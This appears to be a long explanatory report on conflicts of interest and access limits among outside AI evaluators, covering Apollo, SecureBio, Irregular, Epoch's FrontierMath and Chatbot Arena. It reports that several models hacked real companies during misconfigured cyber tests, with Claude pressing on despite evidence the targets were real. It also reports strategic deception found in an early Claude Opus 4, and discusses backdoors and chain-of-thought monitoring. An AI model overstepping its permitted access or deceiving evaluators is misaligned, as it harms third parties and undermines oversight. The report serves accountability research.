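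The prospect of repeat business puts more direct pressure on Apollo. Of the 16 system card entries on Apollo's page, 12 are for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. The page does not give the value of any contract, so OpenAI's share of Apollo's income could be much larger or smaller than three quarters. Still, an evaluator that has worked on 12 of one company's releases has reason to want to work on the next one. Apollo bans payment that depends on the result, but a company unhappy with a result could still stop hiring it.

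Apollo's finances in 2024 suggest how much losing a client could hurt. It had about nine months of spending in reserve and aimed never to fall below six, leaving a three-month cushion. If its income had matched its spending and it had then lost a client that supplied a quarter of that income, the cushion would have lasted a year. If the client had supplied half, the cushion would have lasted six months. Apollo could have survived either loss, but probably only by cutting its plans or finding new money quickly. It has since raised investment, which makes it less vulnerable to losing any one client but gives it investors who will want sales to grow.

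The client also influences the scope of the work. Apollo can test only the versions it receives, and in 2026 it argued that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Even an honest evaluator could therefore miss such problems. In November 2026 Apollo agreed to place six evaluators inside OpenAI for four months, which should let it see more. But OpenAI will choose which employees they can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

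Watcher, Apollo's software for monitoring AI agents, could create another conflict. Apollo says it is prioritizing companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, which could include the developers it evaluates. Its announcements do not name any customers, so this is a risk and not a known conflict. If a developer bought Watcher for thousands of its engineers, the contract could be worth far more to Apollo than an evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions for consulting while Andersen was auditing it. Apollo may also be biased in the opposite direction, because finding that agents are dangerous helps sell software for monitoring them, but there is no good reason to assume that the two biases cancel out.

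Koivula and Tlaie also worry about assessors who later take jobs at the companies they assessed, a risk that METR faces too. Mikita Balesni, one of the three employees OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026, was a founding member of Apollo. His case shows that an assessor who joins a company can keep pressing for outside scrutiny.

Apollo also has reasons not to favor its clients, including its reputation. Governments, donors and other developers would have less reason to hire or support Apollo if they learned it had softened a finding to please a client. This deterrent is strongest when others can check the results, as they could with the detailed paper on o1. It is weaker for a short statement in a system card about an unreleased checkpoint that nobody else can test.

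Having several clients also helps, because Apollo can risk annoying one of them. By the end of 2024 it was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and starting with Amazon and Microsoft. Apollo has made a similar argument about reviews of how developers train their models. It says outside evaluators can build expertise and use it across many developers, but only if such reviews become normal practice and not an arrangement with "a single cooperative developer." By that standard, Apollo's published record is still too concentrated, since three quarters of the entries are for OpenAI.

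Apollo's published norms make it easier to catch it breaking its commitments. If it took a grant from OpenAI, anyone could point to the rule against it. But nobody outside Apollo is responsible for checking that it follows its rules, and the main pressure on it is the hope of being hired again, which the rules don't forbid.

### The advice on Claude Opus 4

The best evidence that Apollo can resist this pressure comes from its 2025 test of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the model engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had studied before. It advised Anthropic not to release that version, and Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card.

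This serious warning about a client's flagship product did not end the relationship. Apollo was involved in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September and Opus 4.6 the following February, though it declined to assess Opus 4.6. No later Anthropic model appears on Apollo's list, whose latest entry is from July 2026. The list includes no explanation for the gap, which could reflect a decision by either side or tests that Apollo left off the list.

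Apollo's advice would be stronger evidence if following it had required a sacrifice from Anthropic. The advice concerned an early version, and Anthropic released a later one. A company can publish harsh criticism of a version it has replaced without giving up a launch, and may even look responsible for doing so. Advice against the version a company planned to release the next week would have been a much harder test for both Apollo and Anthropic.

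Apollo's accounts of its finances mention contracts with frontier AI companies without naming them, and its list of evaluations does not show which ones were paid for, so neither settles whether Anthropic paid for this test. Apollo's policy of generally asking for market rates appeared six months later and does not settle it either. The case shows that an evaluator can tell a developer not to release a model while depending on that developer for access. If Anthropic paid, it also shows that an evaluator can do this while taking the developer's money.

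One published warning also cannot show how often warnings go unpublished. Apollo says it ran evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025, but its list for that year includes only OpenAI and Anthropic. The other results may have appeared elsewhere or contained nothing of interest. To work out how often paying developers allow unwelcome findings to be published, a reader would need to know about every such finding Apollo delivered, including any the developers kept private.

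## Who tests for biological and cyber risks, and on what terms?

Testing for biological and cyber risks takes skills that few AI researchers have. People who write biology tests must know which problems delay real laboratory work, and may have to handle answers that would help an attacker. Cybersecurity testers often run a model with its safeguards off, so they need a sealed network where it can safely attack fictional targets.

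Few organizations can test AI models for biological or cyber risks, and developers keep returning to the same ones. SecureBio's tests have appeared in model cards or risk frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The cybersecurity company Irregular has tested models from the first four. This scarcity gives specialists some bargaining power, because a developer that fell out with one would struggle to replace it. But it also means that the public gets few second opinions, and that one specialist's mistake can affect most of the industry.

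### How SecureBio earns its money

SecureBio is a nonprofit, but it works for developers as well as for donors and governments. Its executive director and its director of AI, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, list several sources of support:

- Coefficient Giving gave a multi-year grant.
- The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, made several grants, including one for research on AI agents.
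- Several developers license SecureBio's tests, and some have commissioned larger projects, such as assessments before a release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European AI Office have contracts that SecureBio works on.

They give no amounts, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the budget depends on developers.

SecureBio also helps build safeguards. It has supplied developers with training datasets, and with lists of dangerous biological topics that they use to filter models' training data. Several frontier models now incorporate this work. SecureBio may therefore have to judge a safeguard it helped design, a problem Apollo could face too. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with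 the labs they assess. SecureBio is not embedded in a developer, but the same reasoning applies to an outside reviewer.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. The full set has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model. Experts scored only 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't require images.

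The low expert score makes the VCT more informative, because a model that does well has learned more than standard material and can answer practical questions that specialists often get wrong. When SecureBio and its collaborators introduced the test in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the experts' average.

Answering such questions is still a long way from carrying out a biological attack. Mueller and Donoughe say it is still unclear how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk. SecureBio has built agentic tests to help answer this. In one, agents used protein-design software effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a multi-step task.

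Developers rely heavily on question sets because they are easy to repeat and compare. They made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*. The VCT was among the three most common.

A developer can also run such a test without SecureBio's involvement. The developer then chooses which version of the model to test, how much effort to put into elicitation and what to report. Beam's developer used only the text questions and stated plainly that its results did not apply to the full benchmark. But even with a careful report like this, readers are relying on the developer's own testing, although the questions came from an outsider.

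### How much has to stay secret

SecureBio keeps several of its tests private. One of them, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Publishing the questions and answers could help an attacker and could let future models learn the answers from the internet. But keeping them private also prevents most outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair or whether a high score means what the developer claims.

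A developer can still describe the size of a dangerous test, the people it compared the model with and the effect on a release without printing any dangerous questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. It covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results affected the developer's decisions. Staff of SecureBio and METR helped write it, so at least some of the specialists who handle dangerous material think developers can be open about these things.

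A decision to withhold a particular finding is harder to judge. A company may remove a paragraph because it would help someone make a weapon or because it is embarrassing, and the public can't tell which. Another qualified reader could, but this field has few of them.

### Reviewing Anthropic's weapons chapter

SecureBio's review of the risk report Anthropic published on August 14, 2026 shows how this can matter. Most press coverage focused on the report's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. The bioweapon filters had been off for the contractor chats for eleven months.

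Reuters reported in October that SecureBio is reviewing that chapter. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish because Anthropic has put it in the lowest of three tiers of access. SecureBio's own terms give developers no authority to remove unfavorable findings, but if it refused to cut a criticism, Anthropic could apparently block publication of the review.

Because the subject is dangerous, there is good reason to let Anthropic check the text. There is less reason to give it a veto over the whole review, since a right to remove specific hazardous details would deal with the danger. Anthropic has accepted a narrower right of this kind in its arrangement with METR, and says its other partnerships are at an early stage.

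Anthropic also said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. SecureBio is therefore assessing a company that is deciding whether to give it better terms. A tough review might show that SecureBio deserves them or might count against it, and SecureBio cannot know which in advance. But SecureBio has already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, which is some evidence that Anthropic will allow it to publish this review too.

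SecureBio co-developed several of the automated tests that Anthropic used to assess Claude Mythos Preview for chemical and biological risks, according to the reference entry *SecureBio*. If the August chapter relies on the same tests, SecureBio will be well placed to notice if Anthropic misread the results, but it will have difficulty criticizing tests it helped develop. Deloitte and Signature Science would have the same difficulty, because they helped develop one set of the tests.

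### Irregular and its clients

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a private company with offices in Israel and the United States. In September 2025 it announced $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. It builds simulated computer systems and hacking challenges to test how well a model can attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes it as a company hired to help test Anthropic's models. Irregular therefore has paying clients to keep and investors who expect it to grow, as Apollo now does.

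Irregular's results mostly reach the public through its clients' system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for instance, had a section on tests by Pattern Labs, as Irregular was then called. The developer publishes the card, so it controls what else readers learn about the tests. In 2026 the public needed to know about failures in the tests themselves, but there was no arrangement for Irregular to report them independently.

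### Tests that reached real companies

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Irregular was not involved, but the incident prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. All three incidents involved Irregular's test environment. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet.

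The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until Anthropic identified all three on July 24. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, so the evaluator learned from its client that its tests had reached real targets. Irregular then told all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), and the public found out later.

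| Models and cases | When the public learned | What the developer said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three cases, the earliest in April | July 30, from Anthropic | A misunderstanding with Irregular had left internet access open |
| OpenAI: one case | By early August, from OpenAI | Irregular had misconfigured the test environment |
| Meta: one case | Early August, from Meta | A misconfiguration; no escape from a secure environment and no advanced attack |
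| Anthropic: a fourth case, from January | September, from Anthropic | A misconfiguration, in a test by the same partner |
| Google: three companies, in May | September 18, when Google confirmed a press report | Gemini had unintended internet access and thought the sites were part of the test |

Anthropic did not name the partner in its September account, but SecurityWeek identified it as Irregular. The cases in the table cannot be added up to count the victims, because the same company could appear more than once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described a fictional target that shared its name with a real company or website.

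OpenAI put the blame most directly on Irregular. Anthropic said both companies could have checked the connections and read the logs more carefully, and that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone." Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the company had worked with its partner on changes to the partner's testing, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*.

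The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google had known about the incidents since the end of July, but it waited about seven weeks to disclose them publicly. Google argued that no announcement was necessary because Gemini had stopped itself in each case and its safety checks had worked. It had told the three companies and the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. But governments and other developers trying to work out how often such tests went wrong were missing one of the largest known cases, and might have gone without it for longer if the Wall Street Journal had not reported it.

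In early August a journalist asked Irregular whether the developers already named were the only ones affected. It replied that its investigation was continuing and that it could not give further details, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular later said it had already told every affected developer by then, so it knew about Google when it gave that answer. Confidentiality terms may have prevented it from telling the public that its own failure had also affected Google.

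### When the evaluator explains its own failure

Irregular first responded publicly by saying that dealing with these risks would take closer cooperation across the AI industry, PBS News reported. It later said that the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all came from the same problem with its test environment, and that no issues remained open. It stressed that no model had escaped from a secure environment or carried out a sophisticated attack. Anthropic, by contrast, had described one of its models going to "extensive lengths" to attack.

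Later in August, Irregular published a post with findings from its internal investigation. The company did not say how many incidents there were in total and examined only one of Anthropic's cases. It argued that the public disclosures concerned a single test scenario and were "not materially separate incidents," but it also linked the internet access problem to many incidents at several organizations. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also complained that the post had no dates and no criteria for checking improvements. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

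An evaluator in Irregular's position has a lot to lose from a full account. It sells the ability to run dangerous tests safely, so a long-running failure of monitoring would damage its business much more than a narrow error it has already fixed. Investigators also need its help, because it knows the test environment better than anyone else. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar stake when models misbehaved in its own tests that summer, but it named the models, counted the incidents, gave times and promised an independent review. Candor may have been easier for the Institute because, as a government body, it had no clients to lose.

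Developers also have a stake in how these incidents are explained. Anthropic conducted its July review with Irregular and concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This conclusion was embarrassing for both companies, but it gave Irregular a problem it could fix and let Anthropic say that Claude had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, which was arguably reasonable.

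In September Anthropic withdrew much of that defense. Its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record, varying the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic concluded that Claude had reasoned with a bias towards continuing its task and had acted recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

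Anthropic attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose quickly, and nothing in its account suggests that Irregular pressed for the gentler version. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself. But the two organizations with the most at stake produced the first explanation, and the public had little other information for more than a month. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which did not build the tests.

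Experts disagreed about how basic the failure was. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that blocking internet access was a matter of "basic control measures" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, thought the industry probably needed new best practices. Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to a person familiar with the matter.

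Irregular seems to have kept its bargaining power after the disclosures. Anthropic thanked Irregular in the post that revealed the three July cases and said it looked forward to their joint work on security. Finding another company able to build such tests would have been slow, and a new one might have made mistakes too.

Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain. A developer that hands over a model capable of real attacks has good reason to check where it will run. But these conditions also let the developer decide which evaluators are competent to test its models, and if they are expensive to meet, they could further reduce the small number of organizations able to give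 a second opinion.

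## What happens when a developer pays for the benchmark?

Some developers license existing tests, such as SecureBio's. A developer can also pay for a new benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing many models. A company that pays for one evaluation may influence what the public learns about one model, but a company that pays for a benchmark may also influence how its models rank against its rivals' for as long as people use the benchmark.

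When a developer pays for a benchmark, the scores can mislead even if the benchmark's makers are honest. The developer may own the questions and see the answers when its rivals cannot. It may test unfinished models privately and report only the best result. It may also influence when scores are published or when readers learn who paid.

### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its problems. Fortune (2025) reported that the problems were new and unpublished, so they could not have been in models' training data, and that existing models solved less than 2% of them.

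On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on the benchmark. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A contractor then complained online that the mathematicians had not been told about this support, and Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized.

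Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

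Epoch also needed permission to name its sponsor. It asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. For several weeks, readers had good reason to think that no developer had seen the answers. They learned of OpenAI's funding on the day the company claimed the record.

The contract is a weaker excuse for how Epoch treated the mathematicians, because it allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying. Many did not know that. According to the contractor's complaint, most believed that only Epoch would use their work. Someone willing to help measure AI might not want to help OpenAI improve it. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have "pushed harder" for the right to tell them about OpenAI's involvement.

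OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. Outsiders could not check this, and the promise covered only training. A company with the answers can score dozens of experimental models and keep whatever methods raise the score, without training on the problems. OpenAI said it had not used the benchmark to guide o3's development. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on held-out problems, which it was still preparing.

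### Two scores for o3

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported that on April 18, 2025, Epoch published its own results for the released o3, which scored about 10%. The random error on tests of this size is about two or three percentage points, so luck cannot explain a gap of 15 points.

The difference in scores had several possible innocent explanations. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, let it compute for longer, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. BusinessGhana reported that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests models on puzzles, had evaluated the December version of o3 and said the released one was a different, smaller model.

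The gap is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI cheated. Like METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, it mostly shows how much a headline number depends on the tester's choices.

Testing models on held-out problems is a more direct way to check whether access to the answers helped. If it did, OpenAI's models should do worse on problems whose answers the company had not seen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a small check using 48 private research-level problems. OpenAI had 28 of the problems with their solutions, and Epoch held out the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, five of them held out. It therefore solved 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of those OpenAI had, the opposite of what an unfair advantage would produce. But eight problems are too few to prove much. If the eight had been drawn at random from the 48, five or more would have been held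 out about 18% of the time.

Epoch has also compared the scores developers reported for their top models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own runs. It found no significant difference. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points.

Epoch published the unflattering o3 score, which contradicted OpenAI's headline figure, even though OpenAI had already paid it to write more, harder problems. The contract probably made this easier, because it gave OpenAI no say over which scores Epoch published. OpenAI kept working with Epoch afterwards.

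### Ownership and money in 2026

Keeping FrontierMath secret, like SecureBio's private tests, made mistakes harder for outsiders to find. In May 2026, Epoch said on its FrontierMath project page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Epoch lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 work with OpenAI, so OpenAI's access to the problems may have been of some use to others too.

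OpenAI kept its special access after the update. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the page that presents the scores, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page for the hardest problems, has the same notice, so readers no longer have to look for the disclosure in a paper's acknowledgments.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached about 90% by the summer of 2026 and that OpenAI's latest models were only a little higher. Anthropic reached that score without the access OpenAI had. But when every leading model scores near the top of the scale, even a real advantage from that access would be hard to see.

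Epoch AI changed the terms for its next mathematics benchmark, a collection of unsolved problems released in July 2026. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* says Epoch alone owns this benchmark. Since nobody knows the solutions, each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed answer. Any company can buy the verifiers, but at launch only OpenAI had. A buyer can privately check as many attempts as it likes. This matters less than it would in an exam, because a correct solution to an unsolved problem is valuable even if it took a thousand attempts.

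Epoch's finances are unusually open. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations from Coefficient Giving totaling about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. This is more than 95% of the money from itemized donations whose amounts Epoch discloses. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have all been clients, but Epoch does not say how much each paid.

Unlike METR, Epoch accepts fees from developers. It aims to charge at least what industry consultants would, so that it does not subsidize its clients, and any profit supports its public research. When it chooses projects, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence. It has also committed to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access agreements, which directly addresses its mistake in 2024.

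With this much donor money, Epoch could probably survive losing OpenAI as a client. It would be in far more trouble if it lost Coefficient Giving, whose links to Anthropic have already caused controversy over METR. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that gains would give it more money when its work matters most. But the stocks also give Epoch, which measures AI progress, a small financial interest in the industry's success.

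### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers gained a similar advantage on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard they had not commissioned. Researchers at UC Berkeley created it in 2023, and it is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. By September 2025 the site had collected more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models, according to Contrary Research.

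*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied about two million of these contests and found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. From January to March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. It found none from academic labs, and the researchers suspected that only some developers knew they could do this.

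Meta also submitted an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversational style. This version differed substantially from the model Meta released, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Its score therefore provided little information about the model people could download.

Private tests also give a company more examples of what Arena's visitors ask, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

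Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They began the study because Arena seemed to be showing one of those models too rarely. They disclosed this interest, but it is still a reason to look closely at their evidence.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a company submits three equally good versions of a model. Each score equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

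The expected size of the gap between any two scores is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. For any three numbers, the distance from the lowest to the highest is half the sum of the three gaps between pairs. The expected distance is therefore:

½ × 3 × 2σ/√π = 3σ/√π ≈ 1.69σ

Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the best score is on average as far above the true value as the worst is below it. The best of three is therefore too high by an average of 3σ/(2√π), or about 0.85 standard deviations. The average excess is about 1.5 standard deviations for the best of ten and 2.0 for the best of 27. Each score is a genuine result, and the exaggeration comes entirely from choosing which one to publish.

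The researchers tested this on Arena by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organizers they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If this was the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation was about 11 points, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable. With that standard deviation, the best of 27 identical copies would, on average, score about 22 points above the model's true score by luck.

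Real candidates for release differ from one another, so a company can gain more by choosing between them than between identical versions. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between.

### Arena's reply

Arena said that all developers could test several versions before release, and promised to state this explicitly in its policy. It argued that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Arena also rejected several of the paper's factual claims and, according to The Decoder, disputed that submitting several versions automatically gives an advantage.

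Arena is right that new votes pull a lucky score back towards its true value, because they are independent of the earlier choice. But a developer that tested exactly ten versions would avoid the provisional label, even though the best of ten starts out with a score about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

New votes also cannot remove the part of the advantage that comes from visitors' actual preferences. If a company tries 27 chat styles and keeps the one visitors like best, that version will keep winning votes after release, even if it is no better at anything else. A rival that submitted only one version could not make that choice. Letting everyone test several versions makes this fairer, though larger companies can afford to produce more of them.

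Under the policy in force in April 2026, a developer must confirm in writing that the version it tests is the one it will release. Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if the released version differs (Arena, 2026). This deals with the Llama 4 problem, but a company can still choose which version to release before it truthfully signs the confirmation.

Arena is also now a venture-backed company that sells evaluation services to developers whose models it ranks. This gives it some of the same incentives as Apollo, including the need to protect its reputation. Customers who dislike their ranking could favor another leaderboard, much as bond issuers can shop for credit ratings.

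### What each safeguard fixes

Benchmark organizations have several ways to protect their scores, and each deals with a different problem.

| Safeguard | Example | Problem it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | Epoch's 20 private Tier 4 problems; ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles | Training or tuning on the answers | Outsiders cannot check the questions for errors |
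| Equal access | Epoch's verifiers, which any company can buy | One company having an advantage that rivals cannot get | Richer companies can make more use of it |
| The evaluator's own runs | Epoch, ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis | Flattering test conditions and selective reporting | The developer may still choose which version to supply |
| Disclosure on the score page | Epoch's notice about OpenAI | Readers not knowing who paid | The funder keeps its advantage |

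The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed why the evaluator's own runs are useful. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed one of the scores for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the announcement's comparison table. The score was 87.8% that afternoon, 78% about three hours later and 83% the next day. OpenAI said it was normal to adjust scores between a draft and the final version, but these changes came after publication.

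The score from an independent run still depends on the test conditions. ARC Prize measured Astra at 99.9% on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with software that used features designed by OpenAI, and at 62.7% with its standard software. Publishing both figures let readers see how much the conditions mattered. ARC Prize had also published two scores for the early version of o3, 76% with limited computing power and 88% without the limit. But it announced those results at OpenAI's launch event, so OpenAI had a big influence on when the public saw them.

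Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a combined index, also runs tests itself. This makes scores easier to compare, but it can't show whether a developer trained its model on questions that were already public.

Epoch's staff tested Google's AI co-mathematician, a system for mathematical research, by typing in held-out problems and collecting the answers themselves. Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the work in progress. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems, a record at the time. But the system did not run under Epoch's usual limit on computing, so its score was not directly comparable with those of earlier models.

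*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids the need for secret answers. The benchmark has 68 unsolved problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a model must write a proof that a computer can check. The problems are public, every model gets the same budget of $300 per problem, and Epoch reports the result for the whole list. Reporting the whole list also addresses a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao about AI's achievements in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Of the five models tested, Astra solved 3% of the problems and the others solved none.

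Few safety evaluations could copy this design, because a computer can check a proof but cannot certify that a model is not scheming or that its advice would fail in a weapons laboratory.

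## How much are evaluators allowed to see?

A safety evaluator has to predict a model's behavior using whatever access its developer chooses to give. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into three parts: the model, information about the model, and time to study it. More of one doesn't easily make up for a lack of another. For example, even with complete information about the training data, an evaluator who sees only the model's answers will struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves).

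### What each kind of access can reveal

| Access | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product treats ordinary customers |
| Model without safeguards | Abilities that refusals hide, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's success against a DNA screening tool |
| Chain of thought | Whether the model reasoned its way to an answer, used a hint or noticed the test |
| Fine-tuning (training the model further on the evaluator's own examples) | Dangerous abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove |
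| Weights and internal activity | Backdoors, or signs that the model is lying or underperforming on purpose |
| Checkpoints | When in training a behavior first appeared |
| Training data | Whether the model solved a problem or had seen the answer |
| Internal documents | Whether the developer's own tests gave different results |
| Staff | Which tests would work better, and which records to ask for |

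Chains of thought are useful even though models don't always report their reasoning faithfully. METR (2025) studied models that used clues to answer questions. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its chain of thought almost always gave an automated monitor enough information to detect that it had used the clue. This is harder to detect when a model can use a clue without writing anything down.

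How to interpret a test result can depend on what was in the model's training data. In 2023 researchers demonstrated GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that people had posted many TikZ animals online, so the model may have seen similar drawings in training. Only someone with access to the training data could check whether it had.

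A developer's staff can point out what an evaluator has missed. After METR's predecessor tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the team find more concerning behavior if it had known more about the team's approach.

Access to a model's internals is the rarest kind. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares testing without it to doing biology without a microscope. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full internal access on a closed model.

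### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels:

- AL1 lets evaluators query the model before release, including earlier checkpoints and a version without safeguards, and read its chain of thought. They also get basic information about its training and at least 20 business days. This might be enough for a minor update.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, and a detailed description of the developer's own tests. It suits a model with a significant jump in capability.
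- AL3 adds full access to the model's internals, a detailed breakdown of its training data, complete internal test reports and more than 20 business days.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today without much security risk. They also found no developer that had given evaluators more than the 20 business days in AL1, the lowest level.

The labels can mislead because people already use them differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defense think tank RUSI, uses the same three names but puts the raw chain of thought in AL2. A developer could therefore claim to offer AL2 while providing access that Charnock and colleagues count as AL1.

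### Testing in days

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, collects testing times from system cards and METR's reports. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen checked only some of it, so individual figures may be wrong. The list also leaves out the many evaluations whose length nobody disclosed.

| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
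| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
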